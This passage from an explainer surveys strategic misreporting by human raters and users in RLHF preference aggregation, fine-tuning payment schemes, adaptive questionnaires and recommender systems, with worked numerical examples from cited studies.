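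3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median for each feature separately. Do this for every possible combination of picks, which gives a whole set of medians.
4. Judge each policy by its lowest value under any of these medians, and choose the policy for which this value is highest.

The last step, the pessimistic one, stops the company from choosing a policy that looks good only because the data contain little information about it.

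In the example with eleven raters, the median weight on bullet points is 0 whatever Tom does, and the median weight on accuracy is 1. With enough labels, the company therefore chooses A.

Taking the median of a single number is strategyproof, but taking the medians of several weights separately is not enough to guarantee strategyproofness. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the average features a policy can achieve form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with any number of dimensions, so the company can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The company sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so the raters in effect hold a majority vote on each feature and gain nothing by exaggerating.

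Real responses often involve trade-offs, since a reply can't be both very short and very thorough. Suppose the company can choose only between response A, with 0.5 of accuracy and 0.5 of friendliness, and response B, with 0.75 of accuracy and no friendliness. Three raters have these weights:

| | Accuracy | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |
| Cleo | 1 | 2 |

The medians are 2 and 2, which give A a value of 2 and B a value of 1.5, so A wins. If Ada claims a weight of 6 on accuracy, the medians become 6 and 2, and B wins by 4.5 to 4. Under her true weights, the winner's value rises from 1 to 1.5. The hyperrectangle assumption rules out this kind of choice, but it is a strong assumption for text.

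Even with the assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof. When a rater's weight on a feature is close to 0, random variation in her labels can give the estimate the wrong sign, so she may gain by exaggerating. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per rater, her gain is at most of order √(d/n), times a factor that measures how well her comparisons cover the policies the company might choose. Exaggeration that keeps the correct signs does not harm the group, and the accuracy guarantee still holds.

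### How accurate the median is

If raters are honest, the bound on the average value lost per rater has two parts. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a similar coverage factor, they are

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The second part grows with the number of raters unless each rater labels more comparisons. Going from 10 raters to 100 makes it ten times as large, and each rater would need to label 100 times as many comparisons to offset that. With 15 features and 100 raters, keeping it to 0.1 would take 15 million comparisons from each rater.

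The real requirement is probably much lower. The factor *k* appears because the proof adds up the possible errors of all the raters, but a median never moves further than the largest error in the numbers it combines. The factor remains in the bound even when all the raters want the same thing.

The first part has a more serious problem. It is supposed to measure the gap between the median weights the method uses and the mean weights that determine total value. This gap shrinks to zero as more raters join only if the distribution's median equals its mean, although Kleine Buening and colleagues state that it shrinks for a broad class of distributions. Suppose 80% of raters give information about the Pell Grant a weight of −1 and 20% give it a weight of 10. The mean is 1.2, so including the information would raise total value. The median is −1, so the method leaves it out, however many raters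 there are. The median stops a small group from changing the result by exaggerating, but for the same reason the method ignores the 20% even if their need is real.

### Charging groups for fine-tuning

Payments can take account of strong preferences without rewarding exaggeration. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a company that sells fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to several groups that will share the result, such as hospitals in one city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company maximises the total reported value, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

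Without payments, a group can usually gain by understating the value of the responses it likes least. Suppose two hospitals of equal size share a model that writes either cautious or brief letters to patients. The first values a cautious letter at 1 and a brief one at 0.5, and the second has the opposite values. The original model writes each kind half the time, and honest reports leave this unchanged. If the first hospital claims that brief letters are worth 0, then under a standard penalty for departing from the original model, the trained model writes cautious letters 62% of the time.

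Sun and colleagues extend the VCG payment by counting the penalty when they calculate how much each group's report costs the others:

| First hospital's report | Value to it | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
| Brief letters worth 0 | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |

The payment also deters groups from overstating their size. In this example, claiming to be twice as large would lead to the same model and the same charge as reporting the false values. For common penalties, Sun and colleagues prove that every other payment rule that makes honest reporting the best choice differs from this one only by amounts that don't depend on the group's own report.

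To calculate the charges exactly, the company must train an additional model for each group, to find out what the other groups would have had without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can use intermediate versions saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the additional runs early, which keeps the guarantee, but the company may sometimes have to pay a group.

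They tested the payment on Llama-2 models with two simulated groups, such as one that wanted harmless responses and one that wanted funny ones. Overstating a group's size or shifting its reported preferences away from the other group's raised the value it received, but raised its charge by more. The tests confirm that such lies could benefit a group if there were no charge, but they do not measure how often people would lie, because no real customers took part.

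This scheme suits customers who already pay for a service and can put numbers on what they want. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies VCG payments for allocating resources among people who only compare outcomes. Hired raters are harder to charge than customers, as was the case with search raters.

### Paying raters for effort and honesty

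Many hired raters care more about finishing quickly than about the policy. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters who choose how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. They define three properties that a payment scheme should have, concerning equilibria in which raters are uninformed, equilibria in which they are honest, and incentives for effort. They propose a scheme, *Acyclic Peer Agreement*, but only "hope to prove" that it has all three.

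Payments based on other raters' answers, such as mutual-information payments, are harder to apply to questions of taste. Two careful readers will tend to agree on whether a comment is abusive, but they may have unrelated preferences between two poems. Their answers then share no information, and neither reader earns anything for the effort. Paying for simple agreement would be worse, because it would reward a low-income student for guessing that most users don't want to read about the Pell Grant.

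A company that uses the same raters repeatedly can also adjust each rater's influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims for a rule under which honest workers gain more influence or payment over the whole period than dishonest ones, while the platform's average regret shrinks to zero. As with forecasters, this works best when people can be compared against a standard of accuracy, which a dispute about values may not have.

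*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a cheaper way to check ordinary users who compare responses. The company shows them responses from two models, one of which it knows to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's responses. This should catch people who click at random. It would not catch someone who answers honestly when one response is obviously better but lies on political questions, and it may penalise a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style.

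### Strategic raters and unstable preferences

The case that raters misreport strategically is still mostly theoretical. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the possibility that raters might try to amplify narratives they favour. In the first version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting is "not a major issue for chatbots" at present, though they expected it to matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions. A rater who is one of thousands and doesn't know how the company combines the labels has little to gain from misreporting. The students in Valencia did distort their answers, but each was one of only eight and had seen how lying could help.

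Ghafouri and colleagues question whether many ratings express a preference at all. Survey researchers have found over decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People may also interpret a word like "helpful" differently, so that they seem to disagree when they are judging different things.

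They looked for signs of this in two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

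Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 a preference formed on the spot. These cases were all inconsistent to begin with, so the shares do not show that most ratings are meaningless. When people rated prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other. People were also scoring single items, and choosing between two responses may be easier to do consistently.

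The inconsistency affected the aggregate results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Inattention doesn't seem to fully explain the inconsistency, which persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

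If they are right about a particular question, strategyproofness has little meaning for it, because somebody whose answer depends on the wording has no fixed preference to report. Kleine Buening and colleagues' model draws a rater's labels from true weights, which this person doesn't have. Random answers would mostly add noise, but if many raters react to the same wording, the reward model learns to score the wording. Paying raters to be honest would not prevent this, because none of them are lying.

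The two problems probably affect different people. When one response is plainly better, most raters can see it and few have a reason to lie. On contested questions, many raters may have no settled view, while those with strong views have a stable preference and a motive to exaggerate it. A company that removes inconsistent raters will therefore tend to keep the raters with strong views, along with anyone who lies systematically. Tom, who chooses by bullet points 99.3% of the time, would pass a consistency check more easily than the ten raters who mildly prefer accuracy.

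## Answers that shape later questions and recommendations

A patient who fills in one questionnaire can influence only one prediction. But many systems use earlier answers to choose the next question or video, so people who answer repeatedly can also influence what comes next. In *active learning*, the learner chooses its own questions. This saves time because the learner can skip questions whose answers it can already predict, but it gives respondents a reason to answer early questions falsely.

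### A lie that improves the next question

Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, use a two-question economics experiment to illustrate the problem. In a version with dollar amounts, a researcher wants to know how likely Iris thinks it is to rain tomorrow, and offers her a choice between a ticket that pays $10 if it rains and one that pays $10 if it stays dry. To find out how strongly she holds her view, the researcher then offers two new tickets, with a lower payment for the weather she chose and a higher one for the other. At the end, a coin toss decides which of her two chosen tickets counts.

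Iris thinks the chance of rain is 30%:

| First choice | Second offer | Second choice | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (honest) | $15 if rain or $7.50 if dry | Dry | ($7.00 + $5.25)/2 = $6.13 |
| Rain (false) | $7.50 if rain or $15 if dry | Dry | ($3.00 + $10.50)/2 = $6.75 |

If Iris lies, the researcher wrongly concludes that she puts the chance of rain between 50% and 67%. Anyone whose estimate is between 20% and 50% would gain from the same lie. Economists usually tell participants how an experiment works, so Iris could work this out. If the researcher had fixed both questions in advance, she would have done best to answer each honestly.

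### Price lists that stop early

Researchers often measure attitudes to risk with a *price list*. The participant chooses between a lottery, such as a coin toss for $10 or nothing, and a sure amount that rises in steps from $1 to $10. The amount at which she switches shows what the lottery is worth to her. An adaptive version stops when she accepts a sure amount. The researcher then randomly picks one of the questions she answered and carries out her choice.

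Suppose the lottery is worth $4 to her. If she accepts $4, she gets something worth $4 whichever question the researcher draws. She does better by waiting for $5, because she then has a one in five chance of getting $5 and otherwise still gets the lottery.

Echenique and Prasad prove that the researcher can still learn the truth if the chance of receiving the sure amount falls steeply enough with each step. A participant who values the lottery at $4 then waits one step too long, and the researcher can correct for this. But with ten offers, the chance must fall by a factor of more than 20 at each step, so someone who stops at the fifth offer has less than a one in 160,000 chance of receiving it, and very little reason to care when she stops.

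Drawing each question with equal probability gives her more reason to care, but the answers may be useless. Under the risk-attitude model that the paper uses as its main example, everyone who values this lottery at more than $2.50 does best to hold out for $10, so the researcher cannot tell these people apart.

A *binary search* is faster. It starts with the middle amount and halves the range after each answer, so it needs about 10 questions for 1,000 possible amounts, while a rising list may need 1,000. But it rewards lying if the researcher pays out the choice from one question drawn at random. Suppose offers run from $1 to $7 and someone values the lottery at $3. If she is honest, she is offered $4, $2 and $3, and her choices are worth $3.33 on average. If she pretends to value it at $5, she is offered $4, $6 and $5, and her choices are worth $4.67 on average. Echenique and Prasad therefore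 make the payment depend only on where the search ends, with the same steeply falling chances. With 1,000 amounts, the chance must fall by a factor of more than 2,000 from each amount to the next.

### Paying for the last choice

For other kinds of preferences, Echenique and Prasad carry out only the participant's last choice, and design the questions so that steering them cannot improve that choice. The simplest version works as follows:

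1. The researcher lists possible preferences, finely enough that one entry is close to any participant's own.
2. The researcher assigns an outcome to each entry, so that a participant likes an outcome more the closer its entry is to her own preferences.
3. She compares the first outcome with the second, the winner with the third, and so on.
4. She receives the final winner.

Honest answers give her the best outcome on the list, so she can't do better by lying. The method works for people who want an outcome close to an ideal point, and for people who judge an outcome by a weighted sum of its features. A variant covers many other families of preferences. These preferences must be continuous and strictly convex, which roughly means that people prefer mixtures to extremes, and no two preferences in a family may imply the same trade-offs at the same outcome.

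The number of questions equals the length of the list, which grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With six parameters and ten possible values for each, the researcher would have to ask about a million questions.

Learning someone's beliefs takes far fewer questions. Suppose a researcher wants to know the probability that Iris gives to each of *n* possible events. A separate binary search for each event takes on the order of n log(n/ε) questions, where ε is the allowed error. But if the researcher pays only for the last choice, Iris can claim that the last event is almost certain, so that the researcher ends the search by offering her a large sure payment.

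To prevent this, Echenique and Prasad use the *spherical scoring rule*, a proper scoring rule. It pays the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, divided by the square root of the sum of her squared probabilities. Each possible belief has its own ticket. If the researcher multiplies the payments by $10, the ticket for a 30% chance of rain pays $3.94 if it rains and $9.19 if it stays dry. That ticket is worth $7.62 to Iris. The ticket for a 60% chance pays $8.32 if it rains and $5.55 if it stays dry, and is worth only $6.38 to her.

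The researcher starts by treating every belief as possible. In each round, the researcher offers Iris a choice between tickets for two of the remaining beliefs, chosen to split the set in a random direction, then discards the beliefs that don't fit her choice. If Iris answers honestly, the tickets get closer to the one for her own belief. No other ticket is worth more to her, so she has almost nothing to gain by answering dishonestly to change later questions.

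With high probability, her gain from lying is at most τ after a number of questions of order

n^(3/2) log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ)).

For a small enough error, this is about √n × log n times as many as the separate binary searches need. The factor √n is a power of n and equals 10 for 100 events, although Echenique and Prasad describe the difference as subpolynomial. The method also requires that the researcher can observe which event happens and that participants want the highest expected payment.

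### Do people steer their recommendations?

On a music or video service, people answer by liking, skipping and watching, and the service responds with new recommendations. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will mostly choose whatever they like best at the moment, without thinking about the effect on later recommendations.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to music in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The songs were always random, and only the instructions varied:

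- Before the first session, the researchers told some participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. They told the others that the study was about the general population's taste.
- Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would pay more attention to listening time. They gave the rest no such information.

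People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs in a session. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and listened to each song for less time on average. Those who thought likes and dislikes mattered most liked or disliked 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most.

Some of the second effect may come from people simply following instructions. If they were all trying to improve their recommendations, the effect should have been larger among those who expected to receive recommendations, but the researchers found no significant difference. They reply that people who read the instructions about listening time used likes and dislikes less than people who got no information, even though those instructions never mentioned likes.

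The experiment shows that people change their behaviour when it affects their recommendations, but it does not show that they misreport their tastes. Someone who marks more of the songs she enjoys as liked is truthfully giving the service more information.

When asked about their own use of such services, about 47% of participants described deliberately shaping their recommendations. This figure is rough because the question suggested examples and ChatGPT's classification of the answers varied widely across ten attempts. Some people withheld a like from a song they enjoyed because they did not want many similar ones. One hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a like to get more punk. Others used private browsing or separate accounts, and one tried to be unpredictable so that YouTube would keep offering new things.

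Other studies found similar behaviour. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and about 60% said they took steps to influence their feeds. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu. To influence their feeds, 20 deliberately ignored or swiped past posts and 19 searched for topics. Twelve stopped using an app for a while or switched to another. Li and colleagues call such actions *intentional implicit feedback*, because users mean them as messages but the platform treats them as ordinary behaviour.

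In a survey of 100 users reported in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 said they had engaged with or avoided content to change what others see. The sample is small and does not represent all users, but it suggests that such steering is not rare.

### Skipping what you like in order to be recognised

Haupt and colleagues model a service whose goal is exactly the same as its users'. It learns from what new users watch, then recommends one kind of content to each. Users know this rule, but the service treats their early choices as their true preferences.

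This version of their example uses different numbers. A video app has football, comedy and opera clips. Opera fans, who make up 40% of users, like 90% of opera clips, 90% of comedies and no football. Football fans like all football clips, 90% of comedies and no opera. The app shows each new user a random number of clips, averaging one of each kind, then picks one kind and shows six more clips of that kind.

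Suppose opera fans skip every comedy at first. The app then infers that anyone who watches comedy is a football fan, and that someone who watches nothing is probably an opera fan. If an opera fan instead watched the comedies she likes, she would enjoy 0.9 of a clip on average. But there is a 24% chance that she would watch a comedy and no opera, and the app would then show her football instead of six opera clips, of which she would have liked 5.4. She would therefore lose 1.3 clips on average, more than the 0.9 she would gain, so she skips the comedies.

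If all opera fans watched comedy, the app would learn that both groups like it and would show it to anyone whose group it could not identify. Nobody would then need to pretend. Opera fans would enjoy 7.2 clips on average instead of 6.3, and football fans 7.7 instead of 7.0. But an opera fan cannot bring this about alone, because one person's choices do not change what the app has learned about the group.

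More generally, Haupt and colleagues prove that when one of two groups distorts its choices, each member of that group would do at least as well if the whole group were honest. The distortions give the service an exaggerated picture of the group.

They also conclude that minority users watch niche clips they dislike. In this example, minority users have no reason to do that, because the app already recommends opera to people who watch nothing. They would have a reason if the app recommended football to those people instead.

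### When a false answer is informative

The person who liked the Blink-182 song misreported their opinion of the song while accurately conveying their opinion of punk. Answers like this may benefit both the user and the service. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives an example in which a user enjoys a few comedies that are unlike the other films she likes. She gets better recommendations by not clicking on them, and the platform also benefits.

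The harm may fall on other people. Many services recommend what similar users liked, so a false like can send a song to punk fans who will also hate it. False likes can also mislead the company about its algorithm. Cen and colleagues imagine a test in which a new algorithm gets more likes than the old one. The company may conclude that people prefer the new algorithm, when they are actually pressing "like" more often to get it to recommend something else.

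Such behaviour is harder for a service to decode than it is for the researcher to correct for the participant who waits one step too long. The researcher's correction works because everyone knows the rule and responds to it in the same way. Users of a real service have different theories about how it works, so one person may skip a video because they dislike it and another because they have seen enough of that kind.

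### Limiting what an answer can affect

A researcher can remove Iris's reason to lie by drawing the question that counts before the experiment starts and giving it to her in a sealed envelope. The researcher then follows her answers to make the choice in the envelope for her. A false first answer may change the second question she hears, but it can't change the question in the envelope. If her answers don't settle that choice, she makes it herself when the envelope is opened. The researcher must not let her rule out any question she hears as the one in the envelope, since she would then have no reason to answer it carefully.

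This lets the researcher adapt the questions freely, without steep payment chances or a special scoring rule. A recommender cannot use it the same way, because users want later recommendations to depend on what they did earlier.

A recommendation service can instead promise to ignore some behaviour, which Haupt and colleagues call an *automatic incognito mode*. If the app in the example ignored comedy views when choosing recommendations for each user, opera fans could watch comedy safely, and the app would escape the trap. In other cases, the service would lose useful evidence. The promise also works only if users believe it. In the TikTok survey, about 30% of people said they would watch a wider range of content if the app had a private mode.

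Haupt and colleagues also suggest starting with clips that are both popular and informative, though these may be hard to find. In the example, everyone likes comedy, but it reveals nothing about who is watching. Football and opera reveal a lot, but each bores one of the groups.

Explicit controls let people say what they want without giving up a video they would enjoy. With a "more punk" button, the Blink-182 listener would not have needed to give a false like. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* recommends going further, with systems that explain their suggestions and let users criticise them.

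Such controls work only if people trust them and can see their effect. In the interviews by Li and colleagues, 21 of the 34 participants had marked posts "Not interested", but some said it took several attempts to make a difference. One preferred to swipe past posts because she worried that if many people pressed the button, the post might not reach those who needed it. Three had turned personalisation off entirely, but all turned it back on because the feed became less relevant.
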